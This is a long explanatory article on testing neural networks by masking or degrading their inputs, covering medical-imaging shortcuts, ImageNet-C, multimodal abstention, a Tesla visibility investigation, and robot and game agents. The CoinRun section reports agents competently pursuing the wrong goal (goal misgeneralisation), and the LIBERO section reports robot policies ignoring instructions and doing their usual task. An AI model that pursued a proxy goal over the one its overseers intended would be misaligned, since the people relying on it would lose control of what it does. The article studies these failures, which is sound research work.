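Replacing pixels at random shows how much accuracy can fall because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on such altered images scored 63.53% on them. Testing only the original network would have suggested that the missing pixels were essential.

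Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost points, but not all of those 63 had been lost because the altered images were unfamiliar. The new network may have learned to use pixels that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is gone. If photographs show cows in meadows, a network retrained with the meadows removed can learn to recognise the cows, and its high accuracy would not show whether the first network had relied on the grass. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites work in which accuracy after retraining tracks how much information the remaining pixels carry about the label. So ROAR is better at measuring what information a dataset contains than what a particular network uses.

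Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have applied ROAR only at small scale for this reason, but considers it one of the more defensible methods because it controls for distribution shift. A tester who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot retrain it.

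Testers can avoid retraining by filling the gap with plausible content. They can use a second model to paint in what might have been there, or average the network's answers over several likely replacements. Sridhar and colleagues object that these methods are complex, often work for only one kind of data, and can add artefacts of their own. A good painting model may also restore what the tester meant to hide, for instance by painting grass back under a cow.

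Vision transformers make it possible to remove a feature more cleanly because they process an image as a set of separate patches. The tester can leave out the patches that contain the feature without replacing them. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, a transformer kept most of its original answers even when large parts of the image were left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also shows masked images that transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 does not. Leaving out patches takes almost no work, but it doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete image.

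Sridhar and colleagues propose a fix that takes less computation and needs only the network's output scores. They fit a small linear correction that makes the answers on masked images match the answers on the originals. For four classes it has only 20 adjustable numbers, and it often performed as well as retraining or better. But the corrected system differs slightly from the one people will use. That is fine for finding out which parts of an image matter to the network, but not for finding out what happens when a camera has a dead patch. There, the strange input is part of the situation being tested, so the tester should not correct the network's reaction to it.

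Testers can also repeat the experiment with several kinds of mask. Jain and colleagues did this for LIME, a popular tool that explains an answer by switching off regions of the image. They used eight different colours for the switched-off regions, and the regions LIME picked out for the ResNet-50 agreed between colours hardly more than random choices would. Using several masks multiplies the number of runs, and agreement between the results is reassuring only if the masks don't share a flaw.

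A human baseline shows whether the altered image still contains enough information for the task. The people who kept 76% of their accuracy on 6×6 tiles showed that most of those pictures were still recognisable. But people may adapt better than networks to odd pictures, so a network could still have failed because the pictures looked strange. Collecting a human baseline also takes time, 35 to 45 minutes per person in that study, and for medical images the people have to be doctors.

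### Scans without the evidence

Many known shortcuts come from medical imaging. The pneumonia network that Delzer and Bender describe used marks specific to each hospital. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists others, including pen marks around skin lesions, the patient's position in scans for COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network that looks for the tube recognises patients who have already been diagnosed and would do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

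Painting over such marks would not be enough. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested how well a network could tell which public collection a chest X-ray came from. The network scored above 99 out of 100 with a black patch of either of two sizes over each image, and about 94 on images shrunk to 32 pixels across. Clues to the source seem to be spread through the brightness and grain of the whole picture. If one source has more sick patients than another, any part of the image could help a network guess the diagnosis.

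Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, hid the part of the image that doctors use, rather than searching for particular marks. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and made five versions of each: the full image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangular box around the lungs, only the lungs, and only the box. Removing the whole box also hides the lungs' outline, which a lung-shaped hole still shows. They trained a separate set of networks on each version and tested them on the others.

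The *AUC* is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when they could see only the lungs. With the whole box visible, their AUC was 0.91.

The score of 0.86 is hard to explain by the strangeness of the images, which normally lowers scores. The 0.47 is weaker evidence, because an X-ray showing only the lungs on a black background is very odd. The fluid also collects at the edge of the lungs, so the exact lung mask may have left some of the real evidence in the "no lungs" images. The team also suspects that the networks use something close to the lungs.

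The box removes most of that doubt. Networks trained and tested on images without the box still did well, with an AUC of at least 0.74 even for pneumonia. Like ROAR, this shows that the rest of the image contains a usable signal. On X-rays from another collection, these networks scored only 0.52 to 0.58 across five conditions, which suggests that much of the signal was peculiar to PadChest. But the networks trained on full images also dropped, to 0.72 for effusion, and those trained only on the lungs did little better than chance. Moving to a new hospital's data also lowers performance for other reasons.

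The team also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. In the images without the lungs or the box, the resident found 2 of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which was still in view. This baseline is rough because it relies on a single reader and a sample chosen by the network's scores, but the gap between the resident and the networks is wide enough to suggest that the networks were using something that doctors don't.

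Hiding a region can also make a network seem more reliable than it is. Sourget and colleagues repeated the test on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full images, 0.78 for networks that saw only the disc, and 0.58 or less without it, which is roughly what one would hope for. They then enlarged the cut-out around the disc only for healthy eyes or only for eyes with glaucoma. The networks that saw only the disc reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. They were sensitive to the disc's size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, so they were probably relying on the wrong feature of the disc.

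### Findings that stay and findings that vanish

Newer systems write whole reports on an X-ray, and a report can mention several findings. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tests these systems on two collections in which boxes mark where each finding appears. It compares the report on the original image with the report on a copy in which one or more boxes are hidden. If the system still reports an effusion whose box is hidden, the paper calls this a *direct shortcut*. If the system stops reporting a visible effusion because a neighbouring finding is hidden, the paper calls this a *contextual shortcut*.

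A direct shortcut may lead the system to report disease that the image does not show, while a contextual one may cause it to miss a disease that occurs alone. Across eight systems, shortcut behaviour varied a great deal with the model and the collection, and the systems that wrote the best reports by the usual scores did not necessarily rely most on the right regions of the image.

One kind of failure is harder to establish than the other. If a model still reports a finding after its box is hidden, it may be using other signs of the same disease elsewhere in the image, but the black rectangle is unlikely to have created the finding. If a finding disappears when something else is hidden, the mask itself may be responsible, because missingness bias can produce the same result, as with the brain tumour that became "healthy". To check for this, a tester needs a mask of the same size over a part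 of the image that should not matter.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran this control in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). They asked systems whether a finding was present in 452 cases, each pairing an X-ray with a region where radiologists had marked that finding. They hid the marked region, then a region of equal size in the far corner, then one in a comparable position, usually its mirror image across the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed for the four systems that showed clear signs of using the image. RAD-DINO, a simple classifier on top of image features, receives no text.

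| System | Marked region hidden | Corner hidden | Comparable region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Masking the finding changed 17.5% of Qwen's answers, but a mask in a comparable place changed 13.5%, so most of the effect had little to do with the finding itself. Without the controls, the 17.5% would look like moderate reliance on the finding. The corner mask probably understates how much the strangeness of a mask alone changes answers, since little of interest lies in the corner. The mirrored mask may overstate it, because some diseases affect both lungs and the mask then hides real evidence. The true figure should lie between the two.

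The finding was present in all 452 cases, so the controls matter even more. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three systems in the table that also read text gave only "no" as an answer to questions about findings. If a mask pushes a system towards "no" for any reason, the test will count the changed answers as reliance on the hidden region.

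RAD-DINO was the most accurate system on questions about findings, at 72.2%, and it changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the team swapped in an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. It clearly uses the image, yet hiding the marked region hardly affected it. It may rely on other signs of the disease, on a second marked region that remained visible in some cases, or on a shortcut elsewhere in the picture. Removing or swapping the whole image cannot distinguish these possibilities, and masking one region shows only that the system does not depend on that region alone.

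All these tests need someone to mark the evidence, but people cannot see some cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for such cues, called OSCAR. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, though clinicians generally can't. A network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease could therefore use sex as a shortcut if its training data contained more sick women than sick men. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under test, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one that predicts sex. It divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and combines the rankings over the whole test set. If the network under test uses a shortcut linked to sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's. The balanced network shows how much resemblance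 to expect without the shortcut.

OSCAR was tested on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The measured resemblance followed the strength of the link between the attribute and the label in the training data, and weakening the regions that OSCAR identified improved accuracy for the worst-off group. The method requires two extra networks and a label for the suspected attribute, so it can locate an invisible cue only if someone already suspects it. It also depends on a tool for scoring the importance of each region, and some of those tools work by masking. Its evidence is a correlation between regions, and two networks can use different information from the same region, as the optic disc showed.

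## Adding noise in steps and switching off sensors

A tester can degrade the whole input in small steps and measure accuracy at each one, whereas hiding one region of an image gives only a before-and-after comparison. The plot of accuracy against severity is called a *degradation curve*. The table gives these curves for two hypothetical networks classifying the same photographs in increasingly thick fog.

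| Fog level | Network A, % correct | Network B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 70 | 78 |
| 2 | 60 | 76 |
| 3 | 50 | 74 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |

Both networks average 50% over the five levels of fog. A tester who tried only level 3 would find network B better by 24 points, and one who tried only level 4 would find network A better by 28. Network A's score declines gradually, so its users would see more mistakes as the fog thickened and could stop relying on it. Network B's score drops so suddenly that its users would have almost no warning. Network B is still the better choice where the fog never passes level 3, but a tester needs the whole curve to find that limit.

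A sudden drop in accuracy can also come from how the tester spaced the noise levels. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy starts to fall visibly at level 3 of one kind of random speckle and at level 4 of another. This does not prove that CLIP handles the second kind better, because level 3 may not be equally harsh for both. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the speckle often hid the object, so a test could only measure whether the model abstains.

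Accuracy does not always fall steadily as degradation increases. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work in which moderate degradation raised the accuracy of models that read images and text. The noise may have hidden misleading cues, much as removing the background helped LLaVA to name objects. An accuracy curve cannot confirm this, because noise weakens the cues and the core evidence together. The curve shows how much degradation a system tolerates, but testers need a conflict or suppression test to find out which signal the system was using.

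### ImageNet-C

The best-known set of degraded images is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 kinds of damage, which they call corruptions, to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which are three sorts of speckle.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
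- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure average performance under everyday damage. Most research on robustness at the time measured the worst case, in which an attacker designs a tiny change to make a particular network fail.

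Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates at the five levels of corruption c, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the *corruption error* is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

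Network A's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, which add up to 250. If AlexNet's add up to 400, network A's corruption error for fog is 250/400, or 62.5%. Network B's error rates are 22, 24, 26, 88 and 90, which also add up to 250, so its corruption error is 62.5% too. The score doesn't distinguish a gradual decline from a collapse, so finding where a system stops working requires the five separate error rates.

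ResNet-50's corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and its mCE was 76.7%. On undamaged photographs, its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Its relative lead over AlexNet was therefore smaller on damaged photographs than on undamaged ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each network lost when images were corrupted. Their *relative corruption error* subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from every term. With a clean error rate of 20%, network A's would be (250 − 5 × 20) / (400 − 5 × 43.5) = 150/182.5, or 82%. ResNet-50's average over the 15 corruptions was 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from higher accuracy on clean images.

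This measure puts accurate networks at a disadvantage because their accuracy can fall further. If a corruption made every photograph unreadable, all the networks would be guessing, and the one with the best clean score would show the largest drop. Still, some networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger design, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%. Training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs plus the repainted ones that Geirhos and colleagues made to reduce texture bias lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

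Small changes can also make a network's answers unstable without changing its average accuracy much. In a companion set of image sequences, each frame differed slightly from the last. When the difference was a small change in the picture's size, a ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, since fog is no longer new to a network that has trained on it. Developers who train on images from the web now break this rule unintentionally. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain blur and JPEG damage. They report that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C and similar tests are levelling off near the top, and that it is unclear whether the models handle unfamiliar images better or were trained on these distortions. ImageNet-C therefore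 no longer separates the strongest models well.

Their replacement has six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. The new images were difficult for models such as Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In earlier comparisons, people usually did better.

ImageNet-C remains useful for comparing training methods on networks that have not seen its corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses it with two other sets, one of ten further corruptions and one of twelve that imitate effects in a three-dimensional scene. Testing on several sets helps show whether a method happens to suit only one of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

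### From artificial noise to real photographs

A program can add artificial corruptions such as fog to a million photographs overnight. The value of these corruptions depends on whether a network that copes with them also copes with the changes it will meet in use, such as different cameras and places. Simply comparing scores can't settle this, because a more accurate network tends to do better on almost every test.

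*Effective robustness* is a way to remove that general advantage. The tester takes a large group of ordinarily trained networks and plots each one's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on the new data. The curve fitted through these points, written β, gives the accuracy to expect on the new data from any standard score. The effective robustness of a network f is how far it lies above that curve:

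ρ(f) = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Suppose that ordinary networks with a standard score of 75% usually get 60% on photographs from a new source. A network that has the same standard score but gets 66% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 6 points. If ordinary networks with a standard score of 80% usually get 66%, a network with those scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though it does as well on the new photographs as the first network.

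*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measured how networks' effective robustness to artificial changes, including corruptions and deliberate attacks, correlated with their effective robustness to natural changes of dataset. The eight correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61 and averaged about 0.2, and three were negative. The researchers concluded that robustness to artificial changes does not, in general, improve effective robustness to natural ones.

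A correlation of 0.61 is not negligible, though, and an average can hide corruptions that predict well. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural changes much better than others, and it gives a method for choosing them. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the corruptions that researchers usually choose. But researchers have to find the better selection by checking it against natural changes they already know, and it may predict an unfamiliar change no better than the usual one.

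Effective robustness also measures something narrower than what most users need to know. A hospital choosing between two networks wants the one that makes fewer errors on its own scans, whether that network is especially robust or more accurate in general. The distinction matters to a researcher who has invented a training method and needs to know which of the two it improved.

Accuracy on clean images does not always predict accuracy on corrupted ones. In the 2019 tests, networks with similar clean scores had similar corruption errors. But for newer models that combine images and text, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions and seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. A developer who expects fog should therefore test the model in fog, preferably real fog, rather than infer its performance from the clean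 score or from an average over 15 kinds of damage.

### Replacing video, sound and text

A system with several inputs can lose one of them completely, or receive one that contradicts the rest. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested ten models that accept video, sound and text together. Their benchmark, OMD-Bench, has a video, a sound recording and a written description for each of 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, thunder and someone playing the guitar. People recognised the subject 93% to 95% of the time from any one of the three alone, so they found no channel much easier than the others.

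Each of the 255 questions requires a fact about the subject, such as the number of strings on a guitar. A model chooses between the correct answer, three answers that would be correct for other subjects, and an option to abstain. The team replaced channels with material about other subjects in all eight combinations, once with real recordings and once with AI-generated video and sound, which makes 4,080 test cases. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy on the generated set, without instructions to reason first. Results on the real recordings were within 2 points of these on average.

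| Channels replaced | Channels still correct | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 90.0 |
| Video | Sound and text | 83.9 |
| Sound | Video and text | 89.3 |
| Text | Video and sound | 70.5 |
| Video and sound | Text | 79.6 |
| Sound and text | Video | 68.7 |
| Video and text | Sound | 36.4 |
| All three | None | 52.6 (by abstaining) |

Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for video and 0.7 for sound. Even replacing video and sound together lowered it by only 10.4 points. When only the text was wrong, the models often followed it, although the video and sound agreed with each other.

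The difference between text and sound was statistically significant for all ten models, and the difference between text and video was significant for six. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may carry more information than the subject's name, so the models may prefer text partly because it tells them more. Equal recognition rates among people do not rule this out.

Their claim that sound harms most models has weaker support. They calculated each channel's contribution as the average change in accuracy when that channel was correct rather than replaced, over all combinations of the other two. Sound's contribution was negative for seven of the ten models. But the correct response changes between conditions: the model should abstain when all three channels are replaced and answer when only the sound is correct. Gemini 2.0 scored 81.8% in the first case and 10.2% in the second.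 A model that abstains whenever its inputs disagree would show the same pattern even if it heard the sound perfectly.

### Knowing when to abstain

Three annotators labelled the test cases. They almost always judged that one correct channel was enough to answer the question, and chose abstention in about 98% of cases where all three were wrong. The *abstention calibration error* (ACE) measures how far a model departs from these rates. If Abs(k) is the percentage of cases in which the model abstains when k channels are wrong, and Abs*(k) is the annotators' percentage, then

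ACE = ¼ × the sum of |Abs(k) − Abs*(k)| for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3

For Gemini 2.0, the four differences are 7.5, 18.2, 42.6 and 16.2, which gives an ACE of 21.1. The last row of the table shows a calculation for a hypothetical model.

| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 15.8 |
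| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 21.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 23.8 |
| Never abstains | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

When every channel was wrong, no model abstained as often as it should have, and VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 chose an answer more than 80% of the time. The models' confidence was little help as a warning. Gemini 2.5 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.7% when all channels were correct and 96.9% when none were.

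A single ACE score doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Gemini 2.0 often abstains too early and VideoLLaMA2 hardly ever abstains, yet their scores differ by little more than a point. A model that never abstained would score only slightly worse than Phi-4. ACE also compares overall rates, so a model could get a perfect score by abstaining on the right number of cases, even if they were the wrong ones.

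It is debatable whether a model is wrong to abstain when two channels are wrong. It might receive a video of a dog, the sound of a bell and a description of rain, with nothing to indicate which is correct. The answer options probably help by limiting the possible subjects. When two models had to write their own answers without options, accuracy with two wrong channels fell from about 66% to about 6%, so a cautious reply seems reasonable without options. The failure with three wrong channels is clearer because no correct channel was left.

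Asking models to reason before answering had mixed effects. Gemini 2.0 improved from 89.8% to 95.6% when nothing was wrong, but its abstention rate fell from 81.4% to 50.8% when everything was wrong. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. OMD-Bench replaces whole channels, so it doesn't test how models respond to a recording that gradually becomes noisier.

### Losing a sensor on the road

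Cars and robots face the same problem with physical sensors. A camera provides detail and colour but needs a clear view. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which pass through fog far better than light. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can replay recorded drives with one or more sensors switched off, just as Al Nazi and colleagues replaced channels.

The measured effect of switching off a sensor depends on the conditions in the recordings. Suppose a car's cameras miss a stopped lorry 1% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in glare, while its radar misses it 10% of the time in both. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the lorry 0.1% of the time in clear air and 4% in glare. Switching off the radar raises the miss rate by 0.9 percentage points in clear air and 36 in glare, so a test only in clear air would make the radar look almost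 useless. Real failures are often linked, because heavy rain can affect several sensors at once, and then a second sensor helps less than this calculation suggests.

A dead sensor is relatively easy to notice because its signal stops. A camera facing a low sun, however, keeps sending images, so the software has to detect that they no longer show the road. Engineers can train a system with sensors randomly switched off, but that mainly prepares it for dead sensors.

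The second kind is the subject of a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this software in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

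NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those that investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

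Tesla began working on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated software, and is looking at six more recent incidents.

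These findings are preliminary. Investigators started from crashes, so they cannot say how often the software detects poor visibility in time and no crash follows. They also cannot tell from nine crashes whether cars with radar would have avoided them. The true number of crashes may be higher, since Tesla described gaps in its data that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence in a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with figures for different severities where they exist, which amounts to a request for degradation curves. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Another question was about an internal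 Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

NHTSA also asked how often the detection software is right and wrong, including how often it raises false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it would give 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Drivers might learn to ignore the alarms, so a manufacturer has a reason to make the software less sensitive or the alert less intrusive, at the risk of missing real cases. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asked what testing that decision was based on.

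Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A few days earlier, NHTSA granted an extension to 23 September for eight of the 24, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the detailed crash data and the material on the radar document. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to mid-October 2026, lists no recall, closure or other step in the visibility inquiry after the March upgrade.

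## Robots and game agents without their usual signal

Unlike a car that loses its cameras, a robot arm that loses its instructions may carry on as usual, because it can often tell from the scene what it is supposed to do. If a table holds an apple and a bowl, and every training example in that scene ended with the apple in the bowl, the arm may put the apple there whether someone asks it to, says nothing, or tells it to stop. As with a missing image, an unchanged success rate after the instruction is removed shows only that the robot could manage without it.

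Failures are also harder to interpret when a system acts. A robot that doesn't complete its task may have been unable to do it, or may have skilfully completed a different task, and both count as failures in a success rate. Each movement also changes what the robot sees next, so a half-finished task can become a cue to finish it.

### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known example of skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong thing comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player is an *agent*, a program that learns by trying actions and favouring those that lead to reward. Its character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles, and the agent earns a reward only for collecting the single coin at the far right.

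Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with the coin in its usual place and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so a perfect score on ordinary levels could not show which goal the agent had learned. The reward was correct, so checking it would not have exposed the problem either.

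Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent scores badly because it competently pursues something other than the reward. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a mechanism with no goal. If the score is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world where they could calculate these probabilities, an agent that always went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a route, and got lost from a new starting point, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so they relied on experiments for CoinRun.

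An agent that runs to the right can look partly successful because it collects some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

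They also tested what the agent was heading for. Like many such programs, it had an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, where the coin had always been, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. When the team made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had therefore learned to go right, and the critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin.

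Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In another maze, keys open chests and only opening chests earns a reward. An agent trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce kept collecting keys it had no use for when the proportions were reversed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) ran similar tests and, to check that low scores did not come from incompetence, also scored agents on the suspected wrong goal and on levels where the two goals coincide. In the key game, no test level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

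A few counterexamples can be enough to prevent the fault. When 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' texture experiments, conflict accuracy fell most when the training set no longer had any images that contradicted the texture. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the cheese always lay near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to enlarge the area where it could appear a good deal before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

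### When the scene gives the task away

For robots, the equivalent of the coin's position is the arrangement of objects on the table. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements of a robot arm. Researchers call this kind of model a *policy*, and often test policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks grouped into suites of ten. The best policies succeed on these tasks more than 98% of the time.

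In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest of the ten models they tested, seemed robust to reworded instructions largely because it did not use the wording. Rewording did relatively little harm, lowering its success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%, whereas moving the camera lowered it to 59.7%. When the team gave the model blank instructions, its success on the Object suite, where the arm has to pick up a named item, stayed almost unchanged. When they changed both the instruction and the goal to another item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

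Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions greatly reduced performance only on the Long suite, whose tasks have several steps, and suggest that long tasks depend more on guidance. Later studies support the result on the Object suite but not this explanation. Other researchers found that the same model did much worse without a usable instruction on the Goal suite than on the Long suite, which is due to differences between the suites.

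Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT to examine those differences, and another 5,400 with a policy called π0.5. In the Goal suite, one scene supports ten tasks, so only the instruction specifies which one to do. In the Object suite, each target appears with its own set of other objects, so the layout identifies the task. In the Spatial suite, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where things start, so the instruction is redundant.

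The formula that Ahmed and colleagues applied to images measures how much information an instruction adds about the task. If ten equally common tasks share one scene, the instruction adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If the layout already determines the task, as in the Object suite, the instruction adds 0 bits, so a policy trained on that suite can reach the lowest possible loss without using its instructions.

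Xie and Alanwar started the arm in the usual position for one task and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They also degraded the instructions in steps, from the original sentence to a paraphrase, a sentence with missing words, random letters and an empty string. After each episode, the simulator checked the goals of every task, so they knew which task the arm had completed even when it wasn't the requested one.

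On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each carried out the swapped instruction 97% of the time. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out 0% to 1% of the time and completed the scene's usual task 97% to 100% of the time. π0.5 completed the requested task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time. The table shows how often each policy completed the intended task when the instruction was gibberish or empty.

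| Suite | What identifies the task | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the instruction | 10–13 | 7–12 |
| Object | The set of objects in the scene | 97–100 | 62–72 |
| Spatial | One goal shared by all ten tasks | 61–64 | 76–79 |

Without a readable instruction, each policy fell back on a default task, which for OpenVLA-OFT was turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it. A policy that always does the same one of ten tasks will be right 10% of the time, so the Goal results do not mean that the policies understood some of the gibberish.

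A single copy of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the suites behaved in the same way, following 98% of swapped instructions on Goal scenes and 0% on Object scenes. So the difference did not come from training a separate network for each suite. Because the network's use of language depended on the scene, a single figure for its "reliance on language" would describe neither case.

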